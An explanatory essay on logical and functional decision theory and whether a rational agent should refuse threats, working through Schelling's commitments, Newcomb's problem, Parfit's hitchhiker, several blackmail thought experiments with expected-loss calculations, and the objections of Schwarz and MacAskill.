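# Logical decision theory and the refusal of threats

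## Threats, promises and the decision theories that disagree about them

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice based on the rule that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It competes with two older and better-established theories, causal and evidential decision theory. All three agree about ordinary choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. They disagree when one party predicts what another will do and acts on the prediction.

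A blackmailer has to guess whether the victim will pay. Proponents of logical decision theory (LDT) argue that a well-designed agent ignores threats made only to change its behaviour, because nobody has a reason to threaten an agent known to refuse. The argument started with imaginary blackmail letters, and people have since applied it to simulated copies of a person, to bargaining and to their own lives. Judging it requires a few definitions from game theory and some idea of why threats and promises are hard to believe.

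### Why threats and promises are hard to believe

A threat here means a declaration that the speaker will harm the target unless it complies, where the harm would not be worth inflicting except to influence the target. The last condition matters most, and it comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he wrote that a person who threatens announces an act that he "would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot even if the trespasser stays. If he says he will call the police, he is giving what Schelling called a warning, because he would want to call them anyway.

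A promise is a declaration that the speaker will benefit the other party if it acts as asked, where keeping the promise later requires the speaker to give something up. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on credible commitments similarly define a threat as a pledge to impose costs and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits.

Threats and promises have the same weakness. When the moment comes, the speaker would rather not do what he said he would do, and the listener can see this in advance. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow himself and a companion to bits unless the companion closes the window. The companion leaves it open. In another example, a robber with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty men. They could make him surrender without a shot if they could convince him that they would rush him at the cost of six lives, and that they would spare his life if he surrendered.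 But nobody wants to be one of the six, and once the robber has dropped his gun, nothing forces the crowd to keep its promise.

The classical remedy is commitment, a step that makes a later choice certain or nearly certain, whatever the agent would then prefer. Schelling's examples include a motorist who drives too fast to stop in time and a ruler who gives the power to punish to sadists, who will want to use it. Unlike a plain commitment, which fixes what one will do, a threat backed by commitment fixes how one will react, so it is useful only when the other side moves first and has heard about it. The threatened harm need not be greater for the target than for the threatener. Schelling and Slantchev both reject that requirement, which game theorists had often assumed, and they are right because the target compares only its own outcomes.

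Schelling shows this with a game between Row and Column, in which Column moves first. If Column takes his favourite option, Row's best reply gives Column 2 and Row 1. Row threatens to answer that option with a move that leaves both with 0. Column ignores the threat if he thinks Row is bluffing, but if he believes that Row has left himself no choice, he takes his other option and gets 1 instead of 0.

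Reinhard Selten later turned the worry about bluff into a formal test. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* recounts that Selten and John Harsanyi credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments. In Selten's best-known case, a chain of shops threatens a price war against any rival that opens nearby. Econlib, an economics reference site, explains that two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. In one, the rival believes the threat and stays out. In the other, the rival sees that the chain would lose money in every town where it fought, and enters. Selten's test, subgame perfection, rules out the first outcome. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* says that players must act rationally at every point in the game tree, including points that their plans never reach.

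So classical theory already gives the target a reason to ignore threats it doesn't believe, but no reason to refuse when the threatener really will carry out the threat. In that case, Column does better to give in and take his payoff of 1. Proponents of LDT go further and argue that the target should refuse even a threat it fully believes, because a threatener who can foresee the refusal has no reason to make the threat. That argument depends on a theory of how a choice relates to someone else's earlier prediction of it.

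### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor (a party that forecasts the agent's choice, perhaps by simulating it, and acts on the forecast) put the million into box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. She has already left, and her past forecasts were right 99% of the time.

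Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it. If she learns that she took only box B, she can be 99% sure that it held the million, so that act is worth $990,000 on average. If she learns that she took both boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average, so she takes only box B.

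An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the chance that box B is full is *p*, the agent expects *p* times $1,000,000 from taking only that box, and $1,000 more from taking both, whatever *p* is. So the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so box B is almost always empty when such an agent opens it.

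Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person does the best she can with the boxes in front of her. The dispute is still open. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

EDT makes its followers rich in Newcomb's problem, but it goes wrong in other cases. Arbital's online article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example. Suppose that toxoplasmosis infection makes people fonder of cats, and that a vet has certified that the cat in front of you is free of it. Someone who saw you pet the cat would think you 10% more likely to be infected already. A follower of CDT pets the cat, but a follower of EDT doesn't, because petting it would be evidence that she is infected, even though avoiding the cat does nothing to protect her. The philosopher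 David Lewis called avoiding an action for this kind of reason "managing the news".

An agent that follows LDT takes one box and also pets the cat. The predictor worked out what the agent would decide, so her forecast depends on how the agent decides, but whether the agent has the parasite does not.

### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares named this kind of link subjunctive dependence, which two events have when both depend on the output of the same function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, though neither calculator's answer causes the other's. If a calculator sometimes malfunctions, or a predictor sometimes misjudges people, the dependence is weaker but still exists. A coincidental similarity does not count as subjunctive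 dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the color of the other.

A choice and a good forecast of it are like the two sums. This involves no backward causation, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their imagined agent knows information cannot travel back in time. In their view, she should not hold an accurate forecast fixed when she imagines choosing differently, because that makes no more sense than imagining a working calculator giving 3159 for that sum.

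Functional decision theory (FDT), their version of LDT, turns this into a rule. In their notation the three theories look like this:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a\right)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\right)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\right)$$

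Each line is an instruction to pick, from the set *A* of available acts, the act *a* with the highest expected value of *V*, the agent's payoff. *P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for what it has observed, and *G* for a map of which things depend on which. The "do" operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one item on the map and lets only the items downstream of it change. A follower of CDT sets her own physical act. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize FDT's alternative as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A follower of FDT sets the output of the function she is computing, which changes both her act and every accurate forecast of it.

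The formulas also differ in how they treat the agent's observation, and the argument about threats depends heavily on this difference. A CDT agent takes its observation as given and discards every scenario in which the observation is false. In the FDT formula, the observation appears only as an input to the function. It specifies which question the agent is answering ("what do I do on seeing *x*?"), and the agent then works out how often it would see *x* under each possible answer.

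Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent and her exact psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of CDT defect because neither can affect the other's choice, so they get $1,000 each. A follower of FDT cooperates because she sees that the same reasoning will produce both choices.

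FDT requires an agent to ask what would be true if its own decision function gave a different output. This is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 did not come to 7336, as it does in every possible world, and nobody has a settled account of how to answer such questions. Soares and Levinstein concede that no full theory exists of these suppositions, or of when two merely similar procedures count as the same. Arbital's answer is that philosophers have often treated causal suppositions as self-evident too, so FDT is at least no more informal than that. This answer is fair for Newcomb's problem, where the story stipulates how the forecast depends on the choice. It is much less reassuring for real blackmail, because the blackmailer may have looked at the victim's bank balance and never thought about how the victim reasons.

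This family of theories was developed largely outside universities. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on the blog *Less Wrong*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in a 2010 paper. The timeless version takes an ordinary causal map and adds items for logical facts, such as what a given procedure will output. In the updateless version, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it might face, including situations that never arise. It is "updateless" because it picks the policy that looks best from before an observation and keeps to it afterwards. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and acknowledge related proposals by academic philosophers, among them Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in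 terms of policies, but they use single acts in their paper because these are easier to follow, and think the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Much of the development took place in unpublished conversation, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation independent of any university. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, in May 2020. Its publication there shows that philosophers think FDT worth arguing about, but not that many of them hold it, and Levinstein and Soares still name EDT and CDT as the leading contenders.

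### Parfit's hitchhiker

One of the older theories gets the money in Newcomb's problem, but both lose in a story that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a selfish driver stops. She will take him to the city only if he will go to a cash machine on arrival and pay her $1,000. She can't make him pay once they are there, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether people are lying. Yudkowsky and Soares value the agent's life at $1,000,000. The agent cares only about his own payoff, so he places no value on keeping his word for its own sake.

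This is a promise in its purest form. The benefit comes first, the cost comes later, and no court or contract connects them.

An agent who follows CDT would not pay once he reached the city, because the ride would be over and paying would only lose him $1,000. He can work this out while still in the desert, so he is lying when he says "I will pay." The driver can very probably tell, and she drives off without him. An agent who follows EDT does no better, because once he knows he has reached the city, learning that he had paid would be bad news.

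The follower of FDT asks what his decision function should output once he is in the city. The driver's judgement depends on that same output. If the output is "keep the money", she reads this in his face and leaves him behind. If it is "pay", he almost certainly reaches the city and is $1,000 poorer. He still reasons this way after he arrives. Although he knows he is safe, he pays, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines that the driver left him behind.

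Yudkowsky and Soares do not work out the expected losses, but we can calculate them from the figures if we assume that the driver is equally good at recognising honest people and liars.

| What the agent would do in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gets the ride, pays $1,000 | Dies, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Keep the money | Dies, loses $1,000,000 | Gets the ride, pays nothing | $990,000 |

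The driver's accuracy can be far lower than 99%. On these figures, the payer comes out ahead once it passes about 50.03%, because a life is worth so much more than the fare. But her judgement must depend on what he would really do. If she goes by his clothes or a pleasant voice instead, being willing to pay gains him nothing, and a follower of FDT who knew this would keep his money too.

A follower of CDT stranded in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to pay, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had done so, without needing the contract. Schelling's examples of the speeding motorist and the hired sadist use commitments to gain credibility that an agent who behaves this way would already have, at least with people who can predict its behaviour. That credibility would also make its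 own threats easier to believe. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this argument. They hold that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and also rational, having failed to do so, to keep the money.

Many people feel strongly that the hitchhiker should pay, but this supports LDT less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the story has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before choosing. The most common view of that problem is that one should take both boxes. They conclude that intuitions which shift so easily with the wording deserve little trust, and they argue from the payoffs instead. That seems right, but it means they can't appeal to intuitions about the hitchhiker either. Readers who want him to pay may simply think that he owes the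 driver something for saving his life.

The driver stops because she expects to be paid, and a blackmailer who can judge people equally well sends her letter for the same reason. The agent wants the ride but not the letter. A follower of FDT therefore pays the driver, even though he has nothing more to gain from her, and refuses the blackmailer, even though she can still ruin him. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse the driver and pay the blackmailer. Treating the two differently makes sense only if the agent can tell which sort of person is asking for the money. The form of the demand is a poor guide, since a bank that will repossess a house after missed payments also harms people who refuse to pay.

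## A blackmailer who can predict the victim

Yudkowsky and Soares test the refusal of threats on a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and it stops only if the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. A letter explaining this goes out to him as soon as the program starts.

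The blackmailer wants the money but is afraid of incriminating herself. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that he will pay on receiving the letter. When the letter arrives, should he pay?

This is a threat in the strict sense, because publication would hurt the blackmailer as much as the victim and she would never choose it for its own sake. It is also fully believable, because she no longer has a choice by the time the victim hears from her. Any argument for refusing therefore has to rely on her prediction of the victim's response.

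### Deciding with the letter in hand

Once the letter arrives, a victim who follows CDT reasons that he can't change the fact that the blackmailer started the program. He will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, so he pays. A victim who follows EDT also pays because, given that the letter has come, learning that he paid would mean a loss of $1,000, while learning that he refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000.

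The blackmailer can follow both lines of reasoning, so she knows it is safe to start the program. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either victim would have been better off as the sort of agent who refuses, and that both would pay to bind themselves to refuse. Such a contract would be worth up to $1,000 to them if they signed it before the blackmailer made her prediction.

A victim who follows FDT asks what his decision function should output given the letter. The blackmailer's forecast depends on the same output. If the output is "pay", she foresees the payment and starts the program, and he loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she foresees the refusal and does not start the program, and he loses nothing. So he refuses. Since the blackmailer can predict this, she never sends him a letter.

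The victim would reason the same way if he were holding the letter, because a follower of FDT doesn't treat its arrival as fixed while he compares his possible answers to it. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that on a causal map that includes logical links, an agent can already have observed something downstream of the act he is choosing. This can't happen on an ordinary causal map, where anything downstream lies in his future. Parfit's hitchhiker, the post's example, will pay only if he forgets that he is in town before he compares his options. The blackmail victim has to forget the letter in the same way. The post suggests rewinding the agent's beliefs to an earlier state, but makes no specific proposal for how to do it. FDT's refusal therefore depends on a rule about what to forget that nobody has yet fully specified.

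If the blackmailer in the basic version is never wrong, a refuser who has received the letter is a contradiction. A commenter on *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*, a page on *Less Wrong*, therefore calls it a category error to ask whether the victim should pay, because the only real question is what kind of agent he is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent imagines impossible situations, but they say that followers of CDT do too, since they imagine outwitting a predictor who can't be outwitted. The theories are easier to judge if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, because then some refusers do get letters.

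### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser gets it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900, so an FDT agent still refuses.

A group of 10,000 payers would lose $10 million in total. In a group of 10,000 refusers, nine would get a letter and lose $9 million in total, and the other 9,991 would lose nothing.

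Those nine are the hard part of the argument, because each knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that he could save $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say that he should still refuse, because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who does. Critics such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz think that this makes FDT recommend an irrational act. The victim also wouldn't want to switch to CDT just for the occasion, because a decision function that switched whenever a letter came would pay, and the blackmailer would treat it as one that pays.

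The general condition follows directly. Let *C* be the demand, *D* the damage to the victim, and *q* the chance that a refuser gets a threat anyway. Paying costs *C* and refusing costs *qD* on average, so the victim should refuse when

$$qD < C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{C}{D}.$$

A follower of FDT will sometimes pay a blackmailer. In Mechanical Blackmail, *C*/*D* is 0.1%. If the error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and a follower of FDT pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the higher rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110, so they must mean 0.11%.)

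Under this condition, a blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers can't get $1,000 out of a follower of FDT. If her error rate stays the same, though, she can get $800, because paying $800 is better than losing an average of $900 by refusing. He is safe only from demands larger than his average loss from refusing, so the most dangerous threats for him combine a small demand with enormous damage.

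The case for refusing is much stronger in the original version of the story, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called Counterfactual Blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. The demand is two thirds of the damage, so the agent should refuse even if the researcher would wrongly threaten a refuser more than half the time.

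The calculation so far assumes that payers always receive a threat. If they receive one only with probability *p*, paying costs *pC* on average, and the victim should refuse when *q*/*p* is below *C*/*D*. With the figures from Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is more than a thousand times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. If she judges both kinds of victim equally well, her accuracy has to be above 99.9% for this to hold.

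For Parfit's hitchhiker, an accuracy of just over 50% was enough, because being willing to pay risks $1,000 to protect a life worth $1,000,000. Being willing to refuse blackmail risks $1,000,000 to protect $1,000. The hitchhiker's reasoning therefore applies to blackmail only if the blackmailer predicts far more accurately than the driver needs to.

The blackmailer has a strong motive to be careful in this story, because every misjudgement costs her $1,000,000 as well. She expects to profit only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the victim will pay. But if nearly everybody pays, she can be that sure without knowing anything about him.

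### Threatening a mixed group

Suppose that the blackmailer can't read individuals at all. She knows only that a fraction *f* of her possible targets pay, and that punishing a refuser costs her *K*. Each threat brings in *C* from a payer or costs her *K* with a refuser, so threatening pays when

$$fC > (1-f)K, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \frac{K}{C+K}.$$

If the demand stays at $1,000, the share of targets who must pay before threats are worth making depends on *K*, the cost of punishing. When *K* is $1,000,000, as in Mechanical Blackmail, more than 99.9% must pay. When *K* is $10, just under 1% is enough, so a blackmailer can make money even if 99 out of 100 targets refuse. The same formula covers a single target who pays with probability *f*, so refusing only some of the time can be worthwhile.

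*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on a website about risks of extreme suffering, gives an example that falls in between. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000. According to the article, threats are more feasible where most people give in and pointless where nobody does. On its figures, Alice should threaten people like Bob if more than a third of them pay.

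Bob can raise that threshold if he has a button of his own. In the article's example, his button destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button would therefore cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. She would gain by threatening people like Bob only if more than 71% of them paid.

The last two columns of this table apply the two conditions to each story.

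| Story | Demand (*C*) | Damage to target (*D*) | Cost of punishing (*K*) | Target should refuse if refusers get threats less often than | Threats pay an undiscerning blackmailer if more than this share pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| The same with cheap punishment (illustration) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 | 0.1% | 1% |
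| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 10% | 33% |
| Alice and Bob, with Bob's button | $1,000 | $11,000 | $2,500 | 9% | 71% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 67% | 60% |

The fifth column assumes that payers always get a threat, so it applies to a blackmailer who can tell payers from refusers. If she can't, she sends a person the letter whether or not he would refuse, and a follower of FDT pays, just as a follower of CDT does.

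*Blackmail, continued*, a forum post from October 2014, uses American plea bargaining to argue that even a perfect follower of updateless decision theory must sometimes give in to blackmail. The post describes prosecutors who pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one and spare them a trial. To keep this working, a prosecutor occasionally has to take someone who refuses to trial and get him a ridiculously harsh sentence. Someone who announces that he will never accept a plea bargain therefore makes himself a target for such a sentence. If all the accused followed the theory, they would all refuse and the threats would stop, but not all of them follow it. Some readers objected that using a valid law may not be blackmail at all.

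One commenter gives the example of ten refusers among 1,000 payers, and says that the ten are still vulnerable. Whether that is right depends on *K*, the blackmailer's cost of punishing a refuser. With a demand of $1,000, she collects $1,000,000 from the payers. If *K* is $10, the ten refusers cost her $100 in total, so threatening everyone is still profitable. If *K* is $1,000,000, they cost her $10 million, so threatening everyone loses money and the ten refusers protect the payers as well.

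This also shows what a follower of FDT should do in such a group. His decision determines both his own act and those of everyone whose choice depends on the same function. If the people who decide as he does make up more than *C*/(*C* + *K*) of the group, refusing stops the threats even if the rest of the group pays. That share is about 0.1% when punishment costs $1,000,000 and 99% when it costs $10. Ten people in a group of 1,010 are about 1%, which is enough to stop the threats at the higher cost but far too few at the lower one.

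The commenters on *Blackmail, continued* disagreed about which case is more realistic. One compared a typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens many charges, then seeks a reasonable conviction if the accused pleads guilty and the harshest one possible if he doesn't, whatever the accused announced beforehand. Another replied that prosecutors follow the script only because it works. He had seen estimates that more than 90% of cases end in plea bargains, and thought the courts could never cope with ten or twenty times as many trials. The first commenter answered that once an accused person insists on a trial, prosecuting him on many charges costs little more than prosecuting him on a few. This seems the better way to count, because *K* should be the extra cost of carrying out the threat, compared with what the threatener would have done to a refuser anyway. For a prosecutor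 who would go to trial in any case, that may be close to zero.

*K* can even be negative. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a person who carries out a threat may gain a reputation for ruthlessness that makes his later threats more credible, as in the mafia. If that reputation helps him more than carrying out the threat hurts him, he gains by making threats however many people refuse. The author still expects a bad reputation to hurt threateners more often than it helps them, but is far from sure.

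Refusers can try to separate themselves from the group by showing that they are different. One commenter said this works whatever the proportions, provided that the blackmailer believes them. But another pointed out that the blackmailer must also convince the payers that she can tell the difference. Otherwise they will see refusers go unpunished and start refusing themselves. To prevent this, she may punish even refusers she has correctly identified. A refuser's safety then depends on what third parties believe, which he may be unable to influence.

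A Finnish doctor who commented on the post said that relatives of elderly patients often threatened formal complaints or bad press unless a fairly healthy patient went straight from hospital to a nursing home, ahead of others in the queue. The doctor had never given in and had suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing, but thought that lawsuits and hostile publicity made the same threats work on American doctors. This is only one person's account. It shows that refusing is easy when the threatened damage is small, but not that refusing deterred anybody, since the relatives kept making threats.

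### Retro Blackmail

A follower of CDT who sees blackmail coming can protect himself by committing to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein designed another problem, Retro Blackmail, to show that such foresight does not remove the need for a new decision theory.

The trading agent, the virus and the sums are the same as before, but this time the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. She knows this and takes it into account in her prediction.

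The agent would do best to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay. If its original code is of the kind that would make this change, the researcher can work that out from her copy and will keep the virus to herself. But an agent that follows CDT turns the chance down, for reasons that are easy to follow step by step:

- The researcher bases her prediction on the old code, and nothing the agent does now can affect what that code would do.
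- If the old code would rewrite itself to refuse, she won't release the virus, whatever the agent does now.
- If the old code would not, she will release it, and then an agent that is free to pay loses $100 million while one that has bound itself to refuse loses $150 million.

The agent therefore concludes that rewriting itself can't help and may cost it $50 million. The researcher predicts this reasoning, releases the virus and collects her money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being improved.

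An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help the agent either. Even before the researcher had the code, the agent would expect any future blackmailer to work from the original version, which its present choice can't affect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this weakness is general, and that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will do well in prediction problems that begin after the change and badly in those that began before it. In their example, an agent will have to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate because the copy would inherit the change, but once the copy exists, it sees no reason to do so.

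An LDT agent treats the old code as another instance of its own decision procedure, which will reach the same conclusion about the rewrite. If the agent accepts the rewrite, so does the version the researcher is studying, and she does not deploy the virus.

Retro Blackmail separates two ideas that LDT combines. An agent can choose a whole policy in advance, without updating on the letter, and otherwise follow CDT. Soares and Fallenstein find that such an agent refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail, because "never pay" is the better policy, but still pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there, it also has to accept that its choice and the copy's choice are one output. Human victims can mostly ignore this problem because nobody holds a copy of their original code, but it is less far-fetched for computer programs, which are easy to copy.

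### XOR Blackmail

XOR Blackmail, another problem from the same research, looks like blackmail but works differently. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes her a letter and sends it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The question is whether she should pay when she receives the letter.

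| What the agent would do on receiving the letter | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

A follower of EDT pays because, once the letter has come, paying would be proof that she has no termites and refusing would be proof that she does. But paying doesn't change her chance of having termites. Willingness to pay only changes which houses get the letter, as Soares and Levinstein point out, and it costs her $1,000 whenever her house has no termites.

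In Soares and Fallenstein's version, which they called Evidential Blackmail, the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4% chance of occurring and would cost an artificial trader $150 million. The predictor asks for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses $600,000 on average, while one that pays loses $100.2 million, because it also hands over the money in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

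Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking what would have happened if an agent with termites had paid. A follower of CDT says the agent would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which means the infallible predictor would have been wrong. A follower of FDT says the letter would not have come.

In *Termite dilemma*, an online article about the problem, Yudkowsky objects to calling it blackmail. He is right, at least if blackmail involves a threat. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't offer to do anything about them, so he has nothing to threaten refusers with. Refusers may even benefit from him. He can't get money out of them, but he may write to those who have termites to keep up his reputation for honesty, which gives them a free and reliable warning.

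Defenders of EDT can't easily explain the problem away. In other puzzles they have argued that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing further from her act, so she has no reason to choose it for its news value. But here she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2024) makes the same kind of objection with a new case. It argues that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it.

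An evidential theorist can avoid paying by becoming updateless. Before the letter arrives, a policy of refusing is better news than a policy of paying, so an agent who chose her policy then would refuse. *Operationalizing FDT* tests this solution with a case in which the agent had no earlier chance to choose a policy. Very early in life, before hearing of updateless choice, someone finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would not affect whether she dies. The post suggests several ways to resolve the case, and expresses great uncertainty about whether EDT or a theory like FDT better captures the right reasons for a choice.

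XOR Blackmail is therefore good evidence against the ordinary version of EDT, but it has little bearing on how to deal with threats. Followers of CDT refuse to pay the sender of the termite letter but give in to the mechanical blackmailer.

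## A good disposition and a bad act: the philosophers' objection

Academic critics of FDT think the victim is right to pay the mechanical blackmailer. They accept that he would have been better off if he were the kind of person who refuses, but deny that this gives him a reason to refuse once the letter has arrived.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives the plainest version of the objection. It is a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim, who can prevent this by paying $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so even a follower of FDT might get such a demand. The victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn him a useful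 reputation.

Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. People disposed to refuse probably receive fewer demands, and he agrees that this can make the disposition a good one. But a person who already faces a demand can't choose to avoid it. In Schwarz's words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The victim can only choose between paying $1 and refusing, and refusing is worse because the victim then loses everything.

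FDT recommends refusing here less often than Schwarz suggests. If ruin costs the victim $1,000,000, the condition *q* < *C*/*D* means he should refuse a demand for $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer is any less accurate, a follower of FDT pays the dollar, as Schwarz would. The objection still holds, because Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, and FDT then does recommend that the rare refuser who is threatened by mistake accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

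Schwarz also finds it odd how FDT values a refusal. Refusing is supposed to be good because it makes blackmail less likely, so all of its value comes from situations in which there is no demand to refuse. He admits that none of this is a proof, and that neither side can establish its judgement from premises the other would accept.

### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a much starker case of the unlucky agent. You must take one of two open boxes. If you take Left, which contains a bomb, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying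 that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

FDT recommends taking Left. If your decision function gave that output, the simulation would almost certainly have given it too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. If we value a life at $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares did for the hitchhiker, a policy of taking Left costs 10<sup>-18</sup> dollars on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. FDT would recommend Right only if a life were worth more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100.

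The person looking at the bomb is in the same position as someone who refuses blackmail and is holding a blackmail letter, although nobody has threatened them. Both can avoid a catastrophe by paying a small amount, and both know that if they stick to their policy, the predictor has almost certainly misjudged them.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know for certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT doesn't. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

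Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, defended FDT in the comments. He argued that we should score a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. In his view, a decision problem needs some account of how agents get into it, and the story of Bomb implies that most agents who would take Left find an empty box, so the score should count those agents too.

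MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Judging by your earlier beliefs, he says, you should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so you should choose hummus. Demski is right about the sandwiches, and his standard is clear enough to apply. But neither point gives the person looking at the bomb a reason to adopt the standard, since her choice's score under it depends largely on what happens to people who never see a bomb.

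Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it. You see a bomb, so your situation differs from hers, and an updateless agent can take Right without changing the prediction. The simulated person must also see a bomb for FDT to recommend taking Left despite the bomb in it.

### When does a predictor run the agent's function?

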